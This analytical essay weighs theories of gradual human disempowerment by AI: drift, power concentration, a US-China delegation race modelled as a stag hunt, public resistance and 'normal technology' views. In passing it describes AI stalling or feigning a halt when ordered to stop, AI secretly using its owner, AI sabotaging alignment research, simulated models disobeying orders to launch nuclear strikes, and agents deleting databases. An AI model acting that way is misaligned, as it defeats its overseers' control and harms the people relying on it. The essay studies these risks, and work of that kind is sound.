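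The race ending is barely slow enough to count as gradual. Humans lose any plausible chance of control within about four months of discovering the problem, although they live comfortably for another two and a half years. The ending's weakest assumption is that Agent-5 becomes so good at office politics within weeks that every investigator fails. The exact timetable matters less, because AI Futures Project says that its company-head story, which uses the same timetable, should also work on others. The same seems true here, except that slower progress would give investigators more time.

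### Could everyone lose power if AI did what it was told?

Tom Davidson accepts that ordinary market forces could take away most people's influence without anyone trying to seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he doubts that those forces would also disempower the people at the top, unless the AI was misaligned. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. Like Carl Shulman in the debate over the production web, Davidson expects that if alignment works, honest AI advisers will warn these leaders in time. He also thinks the leaders are few enough to make a deal with each other.

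Davidson guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The guess comes from notes that he wrote after a couple of days with the paper and calls very rough.

Some commenters on the original paper thought that even a deal was unnecessary, because shareholders, directors and officials like having power and will turn down any arrangement that would take it away. A defender of the paper responded with an example of two competing teams. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that its human members stay in charge, and the defender argued that it would lose as a result. A sceptic replied that the second team's AI could compete in exactly the same way and let the humans decide what to do with the winnings.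 Who is right depends on how much checking the AI needs, as in the dispute between Critch and Christiano.

The defender's deeper worry was that safe AI will perform worse than unsafe AI, so competition would push people towards misaligned systems even when somebody knew how to build aligned ones. Davidson finds this believable but describes it as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. His tenfold ratio therefore depends partly on how he classifies such cases. If competition causes people to deploy a misaligned system, he counts the result under misalignment, while Kulveit's side would blame the competition.

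Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment. He argues that systems that were decent to begin with would improve one another, while systems bad enough to sabotage the work would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. But someone has to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. In AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain fails to do this because it has few human experts and its AI researchers cannot reliably tell the difference.

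Davidson also tried to build the strongest case for drift. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products based on their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them. Truthful systems make developers look bad, so developers stop offering them on some subjects. People come to accept AIs spending resources on their own projects, and eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for purposes no human values. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because he thinks power will be in fewer hands. A few dozen executives and officials could agree much more easily than several hundred.

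### Would owners keep control?

Davidson argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Kulveit summarised this defence as "everyone owns index funds", which hold small stakes in many companies, and "state taxes AIs". He replied that it is hard to buy a stake in everything while the economy is changing so fast, and that both property and taxation work only while a state enforces them. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state today. Another participant, standing in for Kulveit, pointed out that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he can't earn a living.

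That last point is right about ordinary people, but it is much weaker evidence that the owners at the top would lose out. The same is true of evidence about who can invest. Kulveit's stand-in noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, observed that an American retirement account could not invest directly in xAI but the sultan of Oman could. He thinks the best returns may keep moving out of ordinary savers' reach, and that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would then be more or less the only way to prevent extreme inequality in a fully automated and more stable world. But rules that exclude small savers also exclude AI systems, as one commenter told Kulveit's stand-in, so they mainly enrich the people who are allowed to invest. This supports Davidson's diagnosis.

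People who worry about inequality assume that humans will own the capital, an assumption Zvi questions in *Dos Capital*. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) gives the fullest argument that they might not, using the example of the landed aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and control of politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. Wealth had moved into factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers, who often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords could not charge industrialists the full value of a site because they did not know how much a factory there would earn.

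Millidge supposes that the original owners capture a fixed fraction of the wealth in each economic generation and newcomers get the rest. If that fraction is 99%, the original owners' share halves after about 69 generations. If it is 50%, their share falls to about 3% after five generations, and Millidge thinks the real fraction is probably below 50%. Faster growth also makes the generations shorter.

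The example is an imperfect comparison because aristocrats lost their position to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its wealth in this way, AI systems would have to keep what they earn. Davidson sees no competitive reason for owners to let them, because an owner can leave an AI to run a business without supervision and still collect the profit. Beren Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, although he thinks mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy could produce some. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest. Humanity has no single interest either, which slightly supports Millidge's argument, since some people may profit from giving AI systems more independence than everyone else would want.

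Millidge's point about managers is stronger, because it holds even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already know little about the companies they own, and executives have far more day-to-day control. AI managers would be faster, better informed and harder to follow than human executives. People could remain the legal owners long after they stopped making important decisions. Kulveit makes a similar point about governments, using the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how it is spent.

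A commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliaments and revolutionaries deliberately took it from them, executing Charles I and Louis XVI and deposing James II. Britain's monarchy shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that everyone can gradually lose power at the same time.

Even Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks over decades or centuries, and he thinks their political power will outlast their economic power. Davidson is therefore more convincing about the people at the top, provided that their AI reliably does what they ask, and Kulveit about everyone else, who would depend on property rules and taxes they were less and less able to defend.

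### Observations that would separate the three diagnoses

Some obvious warning signs would not show which of the three diagnoses is correct. For example, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A large rise in the corporate share toward those levels would show that governments depended less on taxing workers, but we would expect that rise under any of the three diagnoses.

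It would be more informative to see whom a government's AI obeys. Kulveit argues that if it serves the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever it recommends, and nobody will really be in charge. If it serves the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship, and he expects both citizens and the state itself to resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first situation would not notice and change the system's goals. Their attempts to do so would be a good test, and so would other events inside companies and governments:

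| Event | Drift | Rule by a few people | Misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone in charge orders a costly halt | The AI stops, and competitors take over the work | The AI stops if the order comes from the ruling group | The AI stalls, or only pretends to stop |
| Officials argue over a series of big decisions | No group wins consistently | The same few people keep winning | AI systems keep gaining autonomy, even at their owners' expense |
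| Independent experts audit the AI | It does what the institution asks | It favours particular people, openly or in secret | It has goals that nobody chose |

Outsiders would struggle to see most of these events. They could more easily observe the number of leading developers and the gap between the AI that companies sell and the AI they keep for themselves. Rule by a few people would be more likely if one developer had a long lead and a much better private model, while drift would be more likely if twenty developers sold similar products. Misaligned AI could arise in either case.

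AI Futures Project points out that a company head whose AI was secretly loyal to him would look basically the same from outside as one whose AI was using him, until the AI turned on him. He could not be sure himself which was true, and that might deter a cautious person from trying to take control this way.

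## The view that rivalry with China requires faster delegation

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears a Chinese competitor, and almost everyone dies. People who favour racing China argue that if the committee had stopped and the Chinese company had carried on, Americans would still have lost control, but to the Chinese government.

### The security case

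Aschenbrenner (2024), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave this argument its best-known form in the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He forecast that automated researchers would compress a century of discoveries into a decade. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the essay, adds that a lead of even a few months could then be overwhelming. If science moves ten times as fast as before, a country one year ahead has weapons that are ten years more advanced at the old pace. Aschenbrenner gave the example of the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology routed one of the world's largest armies within weeks.

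The Trump administration uses similar language. It opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan by describing a race for global dominance whose winner would set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. (CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints the passage with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.) In June 2026 the president ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. His order, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary.

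AI can also plan faster than people. A US Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). At that speed, one side could revise its plan hundreds of times before the other side's officers finished their first. Even Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who support arms control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators, and concede that refusing a better system may look irresponsible.

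The last argument for faster delegation concerns who would be in control. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner feared that if China built superintelligence first, it might establish a lasting totalitarian world regime. Everyone outside the Communist Party leadership would then have lost control, even if the AI obeyed the Party perfectly. This is a serious objection to counting only the risk from AI itself.

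But the argument applies to any country that gets far enough ahead. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher commenting for CNAS, noted that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies and about Washington using its economic power against them. French and Brazilian voters have no more say over the White House than over the Chinese Politburo, though they may reasonably expect one to treat them better than the other. Some people in China make the same argument about the United States. The Decoder quoted Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, as saying that the United States wants an "absolute monopoly" on AI that can find and exploit software flaws.

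### Invest, deregulate, delegate

Washington policy documents about the AI race with China usually contain three demands: spend more on AI, regulate it less, and delegate more decisions to it. OpenAI used China to support all three in its March 2025 advice to the White House, signed by its policy chief (Lehane, 2025). The company asked for new data centres and power supplies to compete with Beijing's resources. It also asked for relief from state AI laws, of which legislators had proposed 781 that year, arguing that they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Finally, it asked the US government to adopt AI as fast as private companies do, because China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and army.

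The Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has the same combination. It calls for faster construction and fewer rules. It also directs the Pentagon to list tasks that AI could automate and to move each one to AI "permanently" as quickly as practicable once it has been successfully automated.

The case for investment is the strongest of these arguments, and it doesn't depend on the others. In October 2025, Lehane wrote to the White House again to warn of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, supported by tax credits, loans and a reserve of raw materials. Congress could approve all of this without repealing any AI safety laws or making generals and benefits officers hand decisions to AI.

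Building infrastructure requires some deregulation. Lehane's example is a power line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete, and a government that wants more electricity has good reason to shorten such delays. Whether a company should test a model before selling it is a separate question. The phrase "cutting red tape" covers both, so an argument for building power lines faster can end up supporting the removal of safety tests.

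Rivalry can also justify more regulation. In November 2026 the United States changed its export rules to stop Chinese companies from remotely using Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. The companies had been getting as much as a quarter of their computing power this way, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). The change, which the newspaper described as giving the United States the upper hand, consisted entirely of a new restriction on business. Aschenbrenner himself complained that AI companies were handing their secrets to the Chinese government "on a silver platter", and he expected a government-run project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. His argument therefore supports closer state supervision of AI companies.

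The case for faster delegation also assumes that waiting is more dangerous than trusting a system that may not do what its operators intend. The Department of War (2026) adopted this assumption in a January strategy memo, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo calls for AI agents to support every stage of battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It does not estimate either risk. The Navy later copied this trade-off into its own strategy.

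Other official texts from the same administration, responding to the same rivalry with China, are more careful about how much imperfection to accept. The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and it proposes research to fix this. NSPM-11 requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo requires speed and safeguards together.

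Aschenbrenner's essay also contains an argument for delegating later, in a section headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend six months testing a system and still be ahead, but a developer with a two-month lead would fall behind if it ran the same test. More investment could therefore lengthen the lead and allow time for caution, but only if the government is willing to give up part of that lead.

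A middle course is also possible. About 30 people, including security officials and AI researchers, met in Ottawa in March 2025 to discuss AI and national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report of the meeting, lists both economic and military decline from adopting too little AI and the displacement of human decision-makers from adopting too much. Its recommendations include promoting reliable AI in general while limiting it in particular areas, such as the launch of nuclear missiles.

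The most worrying effect of faster delegation on security grounds, as far as gradual loss of control to AI companies is concerned, may be that it weakens the government's bargaining position. Nguyen describes the United States as a major customer for systems that it didn't design, couldn't reproduce, and would struggle to give up. NSPM-11 is meant to address this by requiring several suppliers. That protects the government against any one company, but it would be little help if the government wanted to restrain all of them at once.

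### The delegation game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to delegate a class of military decisions to AI. The scores show how well each country does, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival delegates. Both countries therefore delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If these payoffs match the real situation, the hawks are right that an unenforced promise from Beijing is worthless, and Beijing should think the same of a promise from Washington.

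These scores leave out any danger from the AI itself. Automated forces might start a war by accident, or a system might slip out of its operators' control, and neither country could keep the damage inside the other's borders. Take 2 points from both countries whenever at least one of them delegates:

| | China holds back | China delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
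| **US delegates** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If the rival delegates, the country still does better by delegating too, scoring −1 instead of −2. Both holding back and both delegating are therefore stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

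Which outcome the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *c* be the shared loss and *p* the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 3*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and delegating earns 3*p* + 1 − *c*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. If *c* is 2, a country needs to think its rival is more likely than not to hold back. If *c* is 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough. If *c* is 1 or less, holding back is never better. The countries need less trust in each other when the loss is larger, but both have to believe it is that large. If Beijing put *c* at 0.5, it would delegate regardless, and Washington's best reply would be to delegate too, even if Washington was right that *c* was 2.

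Hawks often say that China will delegate anyway, so if America holds back it will face the same danger and lose to China as well. That is correct in the second table, where both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either delegates. It is no longer correct if the second country to delegate adds to the danger. Suppose each country that delegates adds 2 points of danger for both. Delegating when the rival does then scores −3, holding back scores −2, and holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Accidental war between two automated armies seems to be this kind of danger, since a human commander on either side might stop it. If the danger is a single AI system that escapes and harms everyone, a second system might add much less.

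Nobody has measured how much harm faster delegation would do. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All of them escalated conflicts to some extent, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In a later test of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. These were simulations with models that are now old, and human leaders have started many wars. But human slowness has also prevented disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the report and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

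Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might sensibly insist that its rival keep people in command, because it would fear a fully automated enemy more. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took a small step in that direction in November 2024 by agreeing that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement came without inspections, which would be hard to design. During the Cold War, American inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring computing power, which is at least physical and countable. Monitoring it would show how much AI an army could run, but not what a rival most needs to know about delegation, which is whether a colonel was making decisions or just approving the AI's.

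Quick detection would help even in the first version of the game, which has no shared danger. If the rivalry lasts for years, a country that secretly delegates gains 1 point a year until its rival notices, then loses 2 a year once the rival has followed. The claim about decisive leads matters because if a few months alone in front settle the contest for good, the rival has no later years in which to respond. One proposed answer, which its proponents call mutual assured AI malfunction, is to threaten to sabotage any country that bids for dominance. Sabotage that took 2 points from a lone delegator would make restraint stable again, but the saboteurs would have to discover the project in time.

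### Whom the talk of a race serves

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder for the two sides to talk to each other. In the game, if officials hear every week that Beijing will never hold back, their estimate of *p* falls until delegating becomes the sensible choice. Chinese officials who watch them delegate then draw the same conclusion. NSPM-11 asserts that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but its public text offers no evidence for this.

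In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence the Chinese government was sprinting toward superintelligence, but that belief in such a sprint was shaping American policy.

Companies have an obvious interest in that belief. OpenAI's March 2025 submission warned that the United States might forfeit its lead to China unless its companies could go on training models on copyrighted work, which would also save OpenAI a great deal of money. Lehane pointed to DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that the American lead was narrow, while describing its abilities as at best equal to those of several American models. Many groups used the same language. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes a lobby for small technology firms praising the plan as bold action against China's influence. Edwards (2025), in *White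 House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported critics' view that it did the largest companies a favour. Aschenbrenner now runs an AI investment fund worth more than $1.5 billion. (Zhou, who warns about American cyber weapons, sells cyber security.)

A hawk can answer that people often profit from saying true things. Arms makers in the 1930s, for example, had an interest in warning about Germany. That is fair, so a better test is whether a policy would still make sense if the company asking for it gained nothing. Stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips passes easily, since it costs American chip makers sales. Lehane's copyright argument is weaker but has some merit, because Chinese developers probably do ignore American copyright. His argument for a general exemption from state safety rules is the weakest, because he would have to show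 that those particular rules slow American companies enough to matter.

### What China is aiming for

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is presumably what Lehane meant by a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adopting AI, and superintelligence is not among its targets. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 in industry, public services and government.

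This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the race to superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about delegation. A government that wants AI agents nearly everywhere within five years is planning to hand over many routine decisions, whether or not it ever builds superintelligence. Hawks have better evidence that China is racing to *adopt* AI than that it is racing to build superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's published plans. DeepSeek says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. They also compete on price. In November 2026 two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support cheap American models because China's growing dominance threatened US economic security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to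 boost AI to counter China models*. The companies have to rent chips abroad, which suggests that they lack the computing power to match their ambitions, and the new export rule will widen the gap.

The military evidence is more worrying. The Decoder reports that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of public purchasing requests from the People's Liberation Army. They found that it was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and spreading disinformation with deepfakes. Hawks can reasonably argue that these purchases matter more than speeches about cooperation, and that secret programmes may go further. But purchasing requests show what an army wants to try, not how often its officers can still overrule the machines. A Chinese analyst would find much the same list in the Pentagon's requests.

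China's experience weakens the argument that regulation makes a country fall behind in AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering many public chatbots. The rules serve censorship as well as safety, so Americans would not want to copy them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba became serious competitors while following them. The Communist Party's desire for control might lead it to welcome AI officials that never disobey, or to refuse to depend on systems it cannot fully inspect.

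## The view that competition and public resistance would stop the process

A sceptic can accept most of what the other views say about incentives and still doubt that the process would end in a loss of control. People might revolt, employers might adopt AI slowly and keep firm control of it, or competition might leave AI companies with too little profit to dominate politics. Different writers make these arguments, which are not fully compatible. For instance, a revolt would not be the orderly transition that believers in slow adoption expect.

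### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that writers of gradual scenarios have left out whatever would slow the process down. Jedlička examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation and surveillance, add up until society collapses. In Jedlička's reading, both contain only positive feedback loops, which reinforce a change. For example, automation weakens workers, who can then do less to stop further automation. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when automation angers workers and they elect a government that limits it.

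This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do describe institutions correcting one another but expect the corrections to weaken. It fits Sahoo's simulation better, where an institution's ability to question AI can only fall.

Jedlička lists several social processes that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail, and workers who blame AI for a layoff will be angry with AI companies even if the real cause was a cash shortage at their employer.

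Such beliefs matter politically once a union or a party gives people a shared enemy and a demand. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Such movements also provoke opposition. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs at AI companies and their suppliers depend on the industry's growth, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it. The loyalists are a problem for the sceptics' argument because they would be voters with a sincere interest in keeping AI companies powerful.

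Lock-in is an odd argument against gradual scenarios, because it could also entrench dependence on AI companies. Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes hard to reverse because everyone builds around it. For example, Britain's Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846, and the standard lasted. A law passed now that required a person to approve certain decisions might last in the same way, but so might a tax office's dependence on one AI supplier. Jedlička argues only that small early decisions can lead countries to develop differently.

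Countries also differ in their starting conditions. Jedlička thinks the European Union may cope with job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection and stricter AI law, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. This is a fair objection to any forecast that all countries will lose control in the same way. In Critch's production web scenario, however, countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones give in or lose importance. That answers the objection for industries that can move abroad, but less well for schools, courts and hospitals, which have to stay where the people are.

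The last two processes are psychological. People form attachments to machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites a study in which young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom tend to want it back, which psychologists call reactance. An AI system that supervises homework and manages the family budget could therefore create both devoted users and bitter opponents, perhaps within the same family.

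Jedlička expects all this to produce a "social singularity". A singularity usually means the moment when AI begins to advance so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. A social singularity is a political and social break caused by people *expecting* that moment, and it is large enough to redirect how companies and governments develop AI. It could happen before superintelligence arrives and could prevent it from arriving, because forecasts of superintelligence might frighten people into stopping its development.

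In September 2026, the expectation of superintelligence produced demands both to slow AI development down and to speed it up. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how fear took over public debate that month after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Meanwhile, Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever won "super intelligence" would win outright. By Sinha's count, alarm of this kind has taken over the debate at least once a year since 2023, so it can evidently subside without changing the course of AI development.

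Jedlička predicts conflict but doesn't claim that the right side would win. A government that crushes an uprising may entrench the existing order for decades. A revolution might target the AI companies, or the people trying to restrain them. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger argument about that last possibility, because a movement needs something to withhold. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use because studios could not make new shows without them. People whose work nobody needs cannot do that, and automated police would fire on them if ordered to. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt only in passing, but doesn't explain how a movement with no economic leverage would win. The argument about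 leverage fails against early resistance, though, because AI is reaching skilled professionals first, and they are well placed to organise while employers still depend on them. Much therefore depends on whether people become angry before employers stop needing them.

### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can stay in control of AI without a revolt, drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it.

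They expected the transformation to take decades, because after a laboratory advance someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change, all of which happens slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that making a capability available is different from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

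A separate argument, about control, is that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so a more intelligent system cannot remove them. A hospital that lets software make its diagnoses is still liable for malpractice, and a regulator still has to approve the software, however good it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, much as crane operators decide where loads go without lifting them. The title of Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, summarizes the argument well.

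### What happened to the forecast in 2026

Software engineering is the obvious place to test these arguments, because AI is further along there than in other professions and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concede in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that adoption there has been exceptionally rapid. The estimate that adoption would take "decades" therefore does not hold for every occupation.

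Their expectations about jobs have held up better. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of American software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State asks employers that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, which accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Executives at Block and Snap did blame AI for large cuts, but Narayanan and Kapoor point to overhiring during the pandemic at one and pressure from an activist investor at the other. (This is awkward for anyone hoping for calm, since Jedlička would expect the public to believe the executives.)

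Narayanan and Kapoor offer this evidence in defense of their own theory. Layoffs are also a poor measure of automation because, as they say themselves, employers mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer people, which doesn't appear in layoff notices.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers who, with AI agents, wrote eight times as much code but released only 30% more software. They explain the gap by comparing the work to a sandwich, with writing code as the middle layer. AI has reduced the time spent on that layer, but people still need time for the outer two, which are deciding what to build and checking and answering for the result. Reliability is part of the reason. In a paper described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

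Two of their other expectations have held up less well. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments have since found that language models can match or beat paid human persuaders. Changing someone's mind isn't quite the same as getting them to act against their own interests, but the prediction now looks doubtful. In September 2025 they also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, and admitted that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, had told a conference of AI researchers that the possibility deserved to be taken seriously and that the framework holds "unless and until" something of the kind happens. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly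 put everyone out of work.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier inventions, because the effects might be gradual only at first. This is logically correct, but the speed of adoption matters less to this dispute than both sides tend to assume. Christiano allowed up to thirty years for the strangest part of his scenario. People could hand over control as easily in slow steps as in quick ones, so a slow transition helps only if they use the extra time to prevent that.

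The disagreement is over whether companies can choose to keep people in control. If, as in the study of developers, a company's AI writes eight times as much code but human judgment holds releases to 1.3 times the old number, a rival that removed that judgment might in principle release about six times as much as the company. This is a rough upper limit, because more code doesn't mean proportionately more software that anyone wants. Still, the human layers that keep people in control are also the ones a company would gain most by removing.

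Narayanan and Kapoor answer that today's AI is so unreliable that a company which stopped checking it would ruin itself. This argument is persuasive now but will weaken as AI improves. They add that even then, society could keep people accountable through law and shared norms. That would require legislatures to act against the wishes of companies they depend on, and defenders of the gradual scenario doubt that they still would. Institutions can also choose to remove delays in adopting AI, as the American Department of War plans to do by putting new models into use within 30 days of their release.

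Narayanan and Kapoor aren't much troubled by stories of unsupervised coding agents deleting a company's database, because they think such stories make the news because they are unusual. They also say that nobody has good data on whether careless use of AI for serious tasks is increasing. The software example therefore rebuts the forecast of slow adoption, at least in lightly regulated work, but it has not shown that people there are losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest in professions such as medicine, where a named person can lose a licence. European countries regulate more work in this way than the United States does, and may keep that protection longer.

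### Would competition keep AI companies poor?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can, however they divide the output between them. Railways are the usual example, since a second line between the same two towns is very expensive to build and carries few extra passengers. AI looks similar, because training a leading model is very expensive and each answer it gives afterwards costs little.

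*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the resemblance to railways is misleading. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. By one estimate, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a company that waits two years pays an eighth of the price. Railways faced no rivals who could lay the same track at such a discount. Training the most advanced models remains expensive, but a company can charge high prices only for the few things that free models can't yet do.

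People who hold this view also don't expect AI to develop like social media, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Developers now improve models mainly by setting them problems in virtual environments and rewarding correct answers, so a company with a billion users gains little from their conversations. Training too closely on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT began to flatter people.

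Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy that grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times its present size. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together roughly 6% of the economy, but competition keeps their profits to 1% of revenue. Each company then makes $100 billion a year in profit, about as much as Apple or Google makes today, and nearly all the gains go to other people. Goldstein and Salib consider this plausible without calling it likely, and they don't promise that the gains would reach ordinary households.

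This is a fairly good answer to the fear of limitless profits, but not to the fear of political power, because political influence is cheap. Brackwater, the invented company, spent $40 million to change federal law. A company with $100 billion in profit could spend that 2,500 times over. Governments would also depend on these companies, whatever their profit margins, because so much of the economy would run on their systems. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe the four companies as "immensely powerful", and they favour taxes to spread the gains and more public say over what AI companies do.

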